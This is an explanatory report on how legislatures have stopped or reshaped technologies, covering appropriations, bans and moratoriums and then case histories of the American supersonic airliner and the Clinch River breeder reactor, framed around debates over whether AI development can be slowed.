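# When Legislatures Have Stopped or Redirected Major Technologies, and What That Means for AI

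## How a legislature can stop or reshape a technology

A legislature makes a country's laws and approves its public spending. Governments, armed forces and companies usually decide which technologies to build, but a legislature can refuse to fund a project or change the law that applies to it. Several legislatures have done so to projects whose backers thought them unstoppable. In the early 1960s the American aircraft industry and the federal aviation agencies saw the supersonic airliner as "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation", according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*. Congress ended the project in 1971, after nearly $1 billion of spending.

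People now make similar claims about AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, is "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argues, others would build the same thing almost as fast. If every democracy held back, authoritarian states would continue, because nobody could enforce a halt on them. He does allow that democracies could slow down slightly if they denied advanced chips to their rivals. Some legislators have expressed similar views. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found an industry witness and a senator both comparing AI to a genie already out of its bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a subcommittee chair, said of a proposed pause, "I don't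 think it's going to happen." Leach selected representative passages and did not count how many senators shared that view, so the number remains unclear.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. But Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, collects dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many had expected them to arrive, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered. Maas suggests that such cases are easily forgotten because a weapon nobody built gets at most a footnote, and people later assume it could never have worked.

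Votes decided few of Maas's cases, though. Military planners, ministries and inventors made most of those decisions. How often elected legislatures have stopped or reshaped a technology against the wishes of a government or an industry depends a good deal on which tools they had.

### The tools, and what each can reach

| Tool | What the legislature does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an appropriation | Declines to pass the law that releases public money for a program, usually for one year | Programs that live on public money |
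| Rider | Attaches a condition to a spending bill, such as a bar on using the money for one kind of research | Anyone who spends money from that bill |
| Ban | Prohibits an activity in law, with no end date | Everyone in the jurisdiction, whoever pays |
| Moratorium | Halts an activity for a fixed period or until a stated condition holds | The same people as a ban, or a public program, but only for a time |
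| Phase-out | Closes existing installations by set dates | Plants already built and running |
| Licensing | Makes an activity illegal unless a public body has approved it | Private and public work, case by case |
| Study or referendum | Orders an inquiry, or hands the decision to the voters | Nothing directly; it changes what legislators know, or who decides |

The most important distinction in this table is between withdrawing public money and forbidding private activity. Refusing an appropriation doesn't make the work illegal, so a company may continue it at its own expense if the work can pay for itself. Losing the appropriation ends a project that has no other source of funds, but it may hardly affect one with willing investors. In that case, only a ban, a moratorium, a phase-out or a licensing rule will stop or reshape the project.

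The US Congress has unusually strong power over government spending. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that Congress may set the terms of an appropriation or deny it outright. Since the First Congress, it has normally granted money for one year at a time, so opponents of a long project get a new chance to block its funding each year. Congress can also grant money for several years, or until the agency has spent it, which partly protects a project from these yearly decisions. A president cannot easily get around Congress's spending decisions, because one statute forbids agencies to spend beyond what Congress has granted and another limits the executive's ability to withhold money that Congress has granted (*Congress's Power Over Appropriations*).

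Riders exist because both chambers of Congress try to keep policy out of spending bills. Their rules bar most provisions that would change the law but permit a "limitation," a provision that only forbids spending the bill's money for a certain purpose. The difference can be a matter of wording. In an example from Saturno (2023), *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, the chair rejected an amendment to the fortifications spending bill for 1910 that required all material to be American-made, then accepted it once its sponsor had reworded it to forbid spending on any other material. Limitations rest on the principle that Congress has no duty to fund an activity merely because it has authorized it. A limitation applies only to the money in its own bill, so Congress has to renew it for the restriction to last, and a laboratory with private funds can ignore it.

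A moratorium needs a different justification from a ban, since whoever proposes it concedes that the technology may prove acceptable. In the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Development is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. Holding back preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives, so a moratorium is worth little if nobody expects to learn anything while it runs. The paper also argues that the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months now seems premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about the value of learning through development, but it is weaker evidence about the risk, because the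 decision to continue could have been a bad one even though it turned out well.

### How a spending item passes the US Congress

A member of Congress who wants to end a federal program can try to cut its funding through the annual appropriations process. The process starts with the president, who must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February. Each chamber has an Appropriations Committee with 12 subcommittees, and the subcommittee responsible for the program's funding usually hears testimony from the officials who run the program and want the money. It then amends its chair's draft of the bill and votes on it. The full committee also amends the bill and votes on it before sending it to the floor.

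In principle, any member can propose on the floor to strike the program's money. But Saturno and Lynch report that since 2017 the House has taken up regular spending bills only under rules that list in advance which amendments members may offer, usually with ten minutes of debate on each. The Rules Committee draws up the list, so it can keep an unwelcome amendment from coming to a vote. The House votes that ended or reshaped American programs between the 1970s and the early 2000s all predate this practice, so they may not be a reliable guide to what a determined group of members could do now.

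The Senate has no such gatekeeper, but its members can block a bill by prolonging debate, and ending the debate takes 60 votes. An individual amendment is easier to dispose of, because any senator may move to table it. Tabling an amendment has the same effect as defeating it, according to the Senate's glossary entry *table, motion to*. GPO's *Table*, an entry in the manual of Senate procedure, adds that the motion needs only a simple majority, permits no debate and disposes of the question permanently. This makes old roll calls easy to misread. A senator who votes to table an amendment cutting a program is voting to keep the program. A nay can also be a vote to stop a program. The Senate's vote against the supersonic airliner, which Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* records as 46 to 51, was on an amendment to restore the money, so the 51 nays were the votes to stop it.

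The two chambers must then agree on identical text. They can pass amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, with members drawn from the two Appropriations Committees. Both chambers must approve the committee's compromise. If one chamber has voted against a program, legislators who have overseen its budget for years can help restore it at this stage. Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill.

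These steps make stopping a public program easier, in principle, than banning a private activity. A ban needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A program's funding needs the same approvals every time it comes up for renewal, so a single chamber can end it by refusing to pass any bill containing the money. In practice, refusing is difficult because the same bill pays for many other things. Delay also tends to help existing programs. From fiscal year 1977 through 2023, Congress finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four years. When it is late, it usually passes a stopgap law that funds existing programs at about the previous year's rate, and most such laws bar agencies from starting new activities.

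### How parliamentary systems differ

In a parliamentary system, the government holds office only as long as parliament tolerates it. In Britain, a government that clearly loses the support of the House of Commons must resign or seek an election, according to *Confidence motions and parliament*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British research organization. Members of the US Congress can vote down a president's favorite project without removing the president, but British MPs who vote down a major bill from their own party's government may put that government at risk. Prime ministers can make the threat explicit by declaring a vote a matter of confidence, as John Major did in 1993 to bring Conservative opponents of European integration into line. British governments have been defeated on confidence only four times since 1895, most recently in 1979.

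Britain's Parliament also has much less control over spending. Only the government may propose it, under a principle that goes back to at least 1713, and MPs may only try to reduce it, which they have little opportunity to do. The Institute for Government's *Government spending* explains that the Commons debates a handful of departmental budgets each year and votes on the rest in bundles that MPs can reject whole but cannot amend. In 2016/17 it authorized £638.6 billion over three days with "barely a mention" of the sums, according to the MP who then chaired the Procedure Committee. An American-style campaign to strike one project from the budget would have very little chance of succeeding in Britain. MPs who object to a technology have to use ordinary legislation, which means bans, moratoriums and licensing.

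A legislature can impose a technology policy that ministers oppose when the government lacks a majority. A minority government, whose party or parties hold fewer than half the seats, needs votes from other parties to pass any law. Denmark often has one. The Danish Parliament's *The Government* explains that other parties agree not to bring the government down and to help it find majorities, but do not promise to vote for all its bills. A party can therefore keep a prime minister in office and still join the opposition on a particular technology. The government can then accept a policy its own ministers opposed, or the prime minister can call an election or resign. The Danish Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in a prime minister three times in the twentieth century, so the threat of such a vote is real but seldom carried out.

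### Comparing one vote with another

In this report, a technology counts as stopped when a vote ended a program or banned the technology within the voting jurisdiction, even if work continued elsewhere. It counts as redirected when a vote let it continue only in a different form, in a different place or at a different pace. Displacement means that stopped work continues in another country, at another company or under another budget. In arguing against slowing AI, Amodei in effect predicts nearly complete displacement. For past technologies, we can instead look up where the work went and how much of it survived the move.

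The first of four questions for comparing the votes is who formed the majority. A decision made by one party voting as a bloc can be reversed if that party changes its mind or loses an election. A majority of people who dislike a project for unrelated reasons may be harder to assemble, and it is not obvious which kind of majority lasts longer.

Where legislators get their information also matters, because those who run a program usually know the most about it and have the most to lose. The Danish Parliament admits that it has very limited means of gathering facts and depends completely on ministries for them, which is why Danish law treats a minister who misleads it so seriously. Leach found that witnesses in the American AI hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. A legislature that hears only from a project's sponsors can still vote against it, but it will struggle to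 challenge their claims about cost or feasibility.

The third question, about economic conditions, is the hardest to settle. Some projects were already in trouble when the vote came, and a legislature may get credit for stopping a project that would have failed commercially a few years later. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a project was hopeless all along because it doesn't exist today. Telling doomed projects from viable ones takes evidence from the time of the vote about what the sponsors expected to earn, whether private investors would put in money, and what happened to rival projects abroad.

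The last question is whether the decision held. A refusal to fund a technology binds for a year, and the next Congress may restore the money, whereas a ban stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. An assessment of durability also has to consider whether the work moved to another country, because that can happen while the law remains unchanged.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Private companies pay for most of this work. Leach, quoting a 2025 list, names the most influential developers as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). A legislature that wanted to halt the work would have little public funding to withdraw, so the AI bills now before legislatures can affect it only through tools that bind private parties.

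## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

The American supersonic transport, or SST, was a commercial passenger aircraft, but the federal government paid for most of its development. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos 1976), a study for MIT that drew lessons for energy subsidies, found that no company ever agreed to finance an SST alone. Manufacturers argued that it would cost more than the combined net worth of the divisions doing the work. Airlines had just committed several billion dollars to their first jets and, on their own, would probably have waited at least ten to fifteen years before buying a supersonic one. Congress could therefore have ended the program in almost any year by refusing to fund it.

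### Kennedy's commitment and its conditions

President Kennedy's administration funded feasibility studies from 1961, but he hesitated to go further until June 4, 1963, when Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France had agreed the previous November to build together. Kennedy announced an American program the next day. He wanted an aircraft that would fly faster than Concorde, at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound. At that speed friction makes an aircraft's skin too hot for aluminum, so the manufacturers would have to use titanium, which costs more and is harder to work. The aircraft was to weigh 350,000 pounds, have a range of 4,000 miles and cost airlines about as much to operate as an ordinary jet.

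The goal for operating costs looked doubtful from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program". Kennedy himself told Congress that three dangers might justify redirecting or ending the program: engineers might fail to solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not be profitable, and its sonic boom might disturb the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport*, which plainly favors the program's critics, concludes that all three had happened by 1969.

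Kennedy capped the federal contribution at $750 million, or 75% of the expected cost, and wanted manufacturers to pay the rest. Within two weeks four of them, including General Electric, told the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later Administration), which ran the program, that they didn't think they could take part on those terms. In December 1963 two financial advisers Kennedy had appointed recommended a federal share of 90%. The government conceded that share in the development contracts it awarded to Boeing and General Electric at the end of 1966.

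Airlines were cautious too. By June 1967 they had reserved 112 places in the delivery queue, with deposits of $200,000, refundable if the program ended. The FAA and Boeing then raised the price of a place to $750,000 and put the money at risk, and airlines reserved only ten more places over the next four years. This suggests weak commercial confidence, although many interested airlines already had places, and American airlines put up $51 million of risk money at the FAA's request.

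### A heavier aircraft and a louder boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, like the bow wave of a motorboat, and people on the ground hear a bang when the wave reaches them. This sonic boom follows the aircraft along the whole supersonic part of the route, over a strip tens of miles wide, and not just at the moment it passes the speed of sound. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the brief rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 pounds in cruise and 2 pounds during acceleration. The officials behind it expected people to accept 1 pound and probably to object at 2, particularly at night, and they likened 2.5 pounds to thunder or an explosion at close range.

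In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by exposing Oklahoma City's 300,000 people to eight a day for five months, at an average pressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The claims cost the government $218,000.

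Both supporters and opponents of the SST could cite these results. A clear majority thought they could adapt to the booms, but more than a quarter did not, and the booms were weaker than those the SST's specification allowed in cruise. Five months of testing also couldn't show how people would feel after several years. The FAA remained optimistic. The program's director said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted the side effects of other advances in transportation, and many of the agency's market forecasts still assumed supersonic flight over land.

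Boeing had won the airframe competition largely because of its "swing-wing", which would extend for takeoff and landing and fold back for supersonic flight. The FAA hoped this would allow a moderately sized aircraft that could make money with a tolerable boom. But the machinery that held and moved the wing was too heavy, and in October 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing. The FAA could now accept an uneconomical aircraft of the original size, accept a larger one with a stronger boom, or cancel the program. It chose the larger aircraft. An official had already told the *New York Times* in 1966 that the program was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight reached 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

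Airport noise received even less attention. NASA had advised in 1960 that designers should consider it early, but the FAA barely considered noise when choosing General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney.

### What Congress knew, and when

Organized opposition began with William Shurcliff, a scientist who helped run a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings, using only public information. He sent some 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create. He compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies, and bought another 10,000 to mail to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

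The government's own experts privately reached similar conclusions. When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he commissioned two reviews. For the first, panels under a committee of senior officials reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the boom intolerable, and doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets. Another panel questioned whether Concorde was viable, which weakened the original reason for hurrying. For the second, outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government end the contracts. Nixon announced in September 1969 that he would go ahead, because he wanted the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport.

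The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin Democrat, pressed for and obtained the officials' papers, which appeared in the *Congressional Record* that October. The Garwin report remained secret until August 1971, after the program had ended.

The papers Reuss obtained gave legislators an unfavorable official review of the aircraft, but they made almost no difference at first. In December 1969, less than two months after their publication, the Senate voted 58 to 22 to keep funding the program. *The Supersonic Transport* attributes this largely to senators trading favors. Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, the senators from Boeing's home state of Washington, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in other members' projects. When William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the leading Senate opponent, won only 19 votes in 1967, Magnuson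 boasted that he could have taken half of those if he had needed them.

In 1970 critics began to make the same case in public hearings. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May before Proxmire's Joint Economic Committee. He said that 500 supersonic airliners flying in the stratosphere, where the air is dry and mixes slowly, could raise its water content by 50 to 100% over a period of years. The water might warm the earth's surface and destroy part of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. An aide to Proxmire thought the testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to fears that people had dismissed as scare stories.

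Garwin could testify too, even though his report was secret. Committees invited him after Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, mentioned the report in public. Garwin described how the FAA had issued easier specifications each time Boeing failed to meet the old ones. His best-known remark was that one SST would make as much noise at takeoff as fifty jumbo jets together. He put the SST at 125 decibels of perceived noise and the standard for new jumbo jets at 108. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, a difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times the sound energy (10 to the power 1.7), though a listener wouldn't find it fifty times as loud. The Department of Transportation disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses agreed with Garwin.

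In March 1969 DuBridge advised against further subsidy, writing that the aircraft had neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance, but a year later he endorsed Nixon's decision to continue the program and told Representative Sidney Yates, "I am a soldier." Congress didn't create the Office of Technology Assessment until 1972, so members who doubted the administration's figures relied heavily on volunteers such as Shurcliff and former insiders such as Garwin.

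Another former insider, the engineer Laurence Moss, had worked on the SST at the Department of Transportation and now united the opposing groups in a Coalition Against the SST. With two Senate aides, the coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from the free-market Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the program. The department had appealed to local interest by sending every congressional office a map of the subcontract money that the member's state could expect. The coalition responded with a map by George Eads, a young Princeton economist, that compared those sums with each state's share of the taxes and showed that all but a few states would pay more than they received.

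Employment was the supporters' other main argument, and it appealed to labor as well as industry. Their newspaper advertisements promised 150,000 jobs, and George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, led the supporters at the Senate hearings in March 1971. The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief estimated that the program would create fewer than 3,000 jobs in the near future, according to Bell's 1974 master's thesis, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*.

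### The votes

The main votes appear below. The count for May 12, 1971 comes from *SST II* (1971), part of a scorecard of members' votes by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

| Date | Chamber and question | Vote | Effect on the SST | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1969 | Senate: strike the money | 22–58 | Continued | Voteview |
| May 27, 1970 | House: cut off debate, which prevented a roll call on the money | 176–172 | Continued | *The Supersonic Transport* |
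| December 3, 1970 | Senate: strike $289.9 million | 52–41 | Lost its money in the Senate bill | Voteview |
| December 8, 1970 | House: table a motion telling its negotiators to accept the Senate's cut | 213–174 | Continued | Voteview |
| March 18, 1971 | House: strike further funding | 215–204 | Lost its money in the House | Voteview |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate: restore the money | 46–51 | Ended | Voteview |
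| May 12, 1971 | House: spend the termination money on construction | 201–195 | Revived in the House | League of Conservation Voters |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate: strike the revived money | 58–37 | Ended for good | Voteview |

The House vote of May 1970 was closer than expected, but it was on a procedural motion and not directly on the aircraft. Yates had first tried to delete the funding and lost by 86 to 102 on a teller vote, in which members walked past counters and nobody recorded their names. Edward Boland of Massachusetts, who managed the bill, then used the motion to prevent a roll call on the question. The exact margin is uncertain, because Bell gives the result as 176 to 162 instead of 176 to 172.

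After the Senate struck the money in December, a conference committee restored $210 million of it. Senate opponents responded by filibustering the whole transportation budget. The two chambers then agreed to fund the SST at the conference committee's rate until the end of March 1971 and to hold a separate vote on the aircraft before then. The separate vote probably helped the opponents, because House members could reject the SST without holding up an entire department's budget, as rejecting the conference report in December would have done.

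Supporters now argued instead that Congress was deciding only on two prototypes, which couldn't harm the atmosphere and would answer the environmental questions in 100 hours of test flights. Bell doubts that so short a program could have answered them, and points out that supporters were also counting on a fleet, since they had promised that the government would recover its money through royalties once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. Jack Brooks, a representative who had supported the program, told the House that Boeing would owe those royalties only on an aircraft that met certain criteria, including titanium construction (Congressional Record, 1971). Boeing could therefore use the technology that taxpayers had paid for in a slower design without repaying them.

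The debate also covered the program's sunk costs, which nobody could recover whatever Congress decided. Boland had warned in the Congressional Record (1970) that stopping would mean losing the $708 million already appropriated. In 1971 the economist Paul Samuelson answered this kind of argument, telling senators that if losing $800 million was a good reason to continue, losing $1.8 billion would be a far better one. Representative Thomas Pelly of Washington made a stronger argument. Finishing the prototypes would cost $478 million and canceling them $178 million, so the country could have two aircraft for another $300 million. Pelly was right to compare future costs, but he didn't establish that the prototypes were worth $300 million.

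The House first voted to strike the money on March 18, by 217 to 203 in Bell's count, in a teller vote under a new rule that put members' names on record. It then confirmed the decision in the vote shown in the table. The resulting law funded the Department of Transportation until June 30 but left out the SST's appropriation. It also barred the use of its funds for commercial production of a supersonic aircraft, according to the text reprinted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act*.

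Seven weeks later Boland proposed continuing the aircraft with about $85 million that a new spending bill had set aside to repay Boeing and General Electric for their share of the costs. Nixon supported the proposal, and the House approved it. Estimates of the cost of completing the prototypes now ran from $200 million to $1 billion. The Senate rejected the proposal by a much larger margin than in March, and the House accepted the Senate's decision. If the Senate had been as closely divided as the House, the program might well have continued.

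### Why the majority changed

Opponents of the SST had 22 votes in the Senate in December 1969 and 52 a year later. New senators from the 1970 elections can't explain the increase, because the December 1970 vote took place before the new Senate convened. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that seven of the eleven senators who arrived in January 1971 voted against the aircraft, the same split as among their predecessors. Turnover might have mattered more in the House, where the amendment would have failed if six members had switched sides in the final vote in March.

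The 1970 election campaign probably had more influence than its results. Environmental groups had quickly gained strength, and the first Earth Day, in April 1970, fell during many of the primaries. The groups made the SST an issue in several states, and senators who had voted for it came under pressure to say they opposed it. Some may have thought this safe because Proxmire's efforts against the SST had always failed by a wide margin. Once the public knew the aircraft by name, Magnuson and Jackson found their usual methods much less effective. One of Magnuson's aides later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues work only when an issue isn't getting national attention.

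The program's cost also mattered. Boeing was ready to build, so the administration asked for $290 million in 1970, more than three times what Congress had provided the year before. The economy was weak, and the Vietnam War was straining the budget.

To find out which motives mattered, Bell sent questionnaires in early 1974 to nearly 400 people who had voted on the SST. Most of the consistent opponents gave environmental reasons, often alongside economic ones. Among members who had switched from support to opposition, a majority of those who replied still liked the idea of a supersonic airliner but objected to its cost or wanted to pay for other transportation first. Bell concludes that neither the environmental nor the economic objections would have defeated the SST alone. The evidence is imperfect because the initial response was disappointing and members were explaining their votes three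 years later. Some may also have preferred to remember being careful with money rather than yielding to a campaign. Several members who switched credited environmentalists with defeating the SST but gave cost as their own reason.

The majority against the airliner included members of both parties. Seventeen Republican senators, more than a third of the party's members in the Senate, voted against Nixon's position, as did almost half of the House Republicans. Some opponents had narrower reasons. One California representative disliked giving Boeing a monopoly on advanced aviation technology.

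### How the warnings turned out

The economic warnings held up best. After federal funding ended, some tried to continue with private money, but Bugos found that airlines, manufacturers and financiers showed too little interest. Mary Goldring, an editor at *The Economist*, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have abandoned Concorde years earlier if cost-effectiveness had been the test. Britain was bound by a treaty with France, and 60,000 jobs and a loss of face were also at stake. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it for regular service, and they flew 14 between them. By Bell's figures, it used more than six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a full 747. The comparison with the American SST isn't exact, because the SST would have been faster and carried 298 passengers to Concorde's 112. But its backers had talked of selling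 500, and it's hard to see who would have bought that many, especially after oil prices rose in 1973.

Britain and France had started before the United States and continued after the vote, so the vote didn't push development abroad. Supporters had also feared that a family of European aircraft led by Concorde would take 15 percentage points of the world market from American manufacturers. A European manufacturer, Airbus, did eventually take a large share, but with ordinary subsonic jets. In 1971, Karl Ruppenthal, a Stanford professor and former airline pilot, had told the Senate that the real demand was for efficient short-haul aircraft, and that the United States might give up important markets by concentrating on the SST.

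The warnings about noise were also well founded. Nixon had promised in 1969 that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States, and the FAA later banned civil aircraft from doing so. When Concorde was ready for service, some members of Congress tried to keep it out of the country altogether. The League of Conservation Voters' *1975 Scorecard Vote* (1975) describes an amendment to stop foreign supersonic airliners from landing at federally funded airports, and its *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976) describes another to deny them air traffic control. Concorde still began flying to Washington in 1976 and to New York in 1977, reaching supersonic speed only over the ocean.

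The warning about ozone changed most. Train and other witnesses had concentrated on water vapor. In March 1971, one atmospheric scientist estimated that the resulting loss of ozone would cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. A witness for the program answered that this was one person in 20,000, and that anyone moving from Washington to the higher altitude of Boulder, Colorado, would lose about as much ozone overhead. That year Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were the greater danger. He predicted that 500 aircraft could halve the ozone layer within a year. By 1974, *The Supersonic Transport* judged that nitrogen oxides might be much more serious than people had thought in 1969, and water vapor perhaps less serious. The general concern about the exhaust was therefore reasonable, but legislators had heard mostly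 about what now looked like the lesser danger. No fleet of that size ever flew, so nobody could check Johnston's prediction directly.

Congress's refusal to pay for an SST has lasted, even though appropriations come up every year. The head of the FAA said in 1976 that he expected an American SST by 1990 to 1995, but none has entered service. The ban on supersonic flight over land is easier to reverse, because it is an FAA regulation, in force since 1973, that the agency can repeal without a vote in Congress. A representative from Chicago had introduced a bill for such a ban in 1963, but it died in committee. In June 2025 President Trump directed the FAA, in an executive order titled *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, to repeal the regulation within 180 days and set an interim standard based on noise. The order did not itself lift the ban, because the FAA has to change its own rules.

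## The Clinch River breeder reactor, 1970 to 1983

On June 4, 1971, sixteen days after the Senate's last vote against the supersonic airliner, President Nixon asked Congress to support another expensive technology, the breeder reactor. A breeder is a nuclear plant that makes more fuel than it uses, and Nixon wanted the country to demonstrate one by 1980. According to Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel's *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (2009), the demonstration was the highest priority in his energy program.

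Nixon may have doubted the project. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, reports an adviser's recollection that, at a White House meeting, Nixon asked the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency promoting the breeder, whether it was another supersonic airliner. The chairman assured him it wasn't, and Nixon said they would go ahead anyway.

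The AEC planned a 350-megawatt demonstration plant on the Clinch River at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Congress ended the project in 1983. By then it had cost about $1.7 billion, and workers had done little more than prepare the site.

### Why breeders seemed necessary

Ordinary reactors depend on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. But according to the IAEA's *Status of Fast Reactor Research and Technology Development*, when a uranium-238 atom absorbs a fast neutron, it turns, after several decays, into plutonium-239, which can. A reactor is a breeder if it produces more of this fuel than it consumes. The AEC advertised the idea with an arithmetic problem in which Johnny uses three truckloads of plutonium to power New York for a year and has four truckloads left.

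The sum did not include several hazards and costs. Operators have to chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing, and plutonium is much more toxic than uranium and harder to handle. Clinch River's design also used liquid sodium as a coolant, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (1983), Senator Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, estimated that the reactor would need a reprocessing plant and a fuel factory, each costing about $1 billion.

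Such costs seemed acceptable while uranium looked scarce. In 1944 the physicists who had built the first reactor weren't sure the world had enough uranium even for a significant number of weapons. In 1974 the AEC forecast that American nuclear capacity would reach about 2,000 gigawatts by 2008. The actual figure that year was about 100. Cochran and colleagues found that the AEC's cost-benefit studies favored the breeder only because of unrealistic assumptions such as this forecast.

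A group of private companies led by the utility Detroit Edison had already opened a breeder reactor near Detroit in 1963. Part of its core melted in 1966. After repairs, it produced only 3.4% of its potential output in 1971, and it closed in 1972.

### Carter against Congress

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium it had separated with help the United States gave under a program for peaceful nuclear energy. Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had contracts to buy reprocessing plants, and American officials suspected all three of wanting weapons. Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, later told the Senate that 15 pounds of separated plutonium would be enough for a crude bomb. He conceded that nobody was likely to divert Clinch River's own plutonium, but he feared that other countries would find it easier to justify a plutonium industry if the United States had one.

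President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977 and suspended the licensing of Clinch River. According to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, he also thought the project was obsolete, too small and too expensive, and saw less need for commercial breeders.

Congress kept funding the reactor. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* explains that senators compared Carter's plan to Nixon's impoundments, in which a president refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Many also wanted Congress to lead national energy policy. So the project kept ordering and storing components for a reactor it couldn't start building. By the end of 1982, it had most of the parts in hand or on order, and supporters could argue that the project was too far along to stop.

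President Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981, and the Senate's new majority leader, Howard Baker, came from Tennessee. Others in the administration were less keen. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, had called the project "totally incompatible with our free-market approach to energy policy" when he was a congressman, according to Nader in *Technological Dinosaur*. In November 1981 the Energy Department's own research advisers recommended delaying the project.

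### The cost and industry's share

The 1970 law authorizing a demonstration plant limited the government's share to half the capital cost. Electric utilities pledged $257 million, or 64% of the first estimate of $400 million. Their pledge was fixed, but the estimate rose to $699 million in 1972, $1.7 billion in 1974, $2.2 billion in 1977, $3.2 billion in 1980 and about $4 billion in 1983. In late 1975 Congress removed the 50% limit, which left taxpayers to cover nearly all the increase. Senator James McClure, the Idaho Republican who led the project's defense, blamed the government's indecision for hundreds of millions of dollars of the increase. He was partly right, but the estimate had quadrupled before Carter took office.

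By 1983 the pledge was worth about 6% of the construction estimate. Opponents such as the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) usually said 3% because they used a larger total. LCV (1982) compared the pledge with a GAO estimate of $8.8 billion, which covered five years of operation as well as construction. That estimate apparently also included $3.9 billion of interest on federal borrowing, an item that Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) mentions.

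### Allies who disagreed about nuclear power

Until 1981 the project's opponents in Congress were mainly environmentalist Democrats, and most conservatives supported it, as they did nuclear power in general. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was among its main promoters. Then Sokolski, a visiting scholar there, began testifying against the reactor. When Heritage's research director questioned him, Sokolski asked why the foundation was supporting the most expensive public works project ever in Howard Baker's home state. Heritage disliked Baker, a moderate who had often obstructed its aims, and within days it asked Sokolski to write a paper condemning the reactor.

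A participant told this story almost forty years later, and he gave himself a large part in it. *Science* did report a similar rumor in 1982, that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for helping to pass a tax increase. Sokolski, by then on Humphrey's staff, played down the rumor without denying it and told the magazine that the real issue was wasteful spending.

The National Taxpayers Union, which opposed government waste, joined Friends of the Earth, Public Citizen's lobbying group Congress Watch, the United Methodist Church and the free-market Council for a Competitive Economy in a Taxpayers Coalition Against Clinch River. The Heritage Foundation worked alongside the coalition. Environmental groups wanted to keep plutonium out of ordinary commerce, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982) warned that terrorists could easily turn it into weapons.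 Ralph Nader, Public Citizen's founder, objected to companies living on subsidies and thought the money should go to energy conservation and solar power. Heritage liked nuclear power but didn't want the government to choose which kind would succeed. Writing for the foundation in December, Sokolski (1982) accepted that the country might eventually need some breeder, but thought this one would yield "at best a dated technology".

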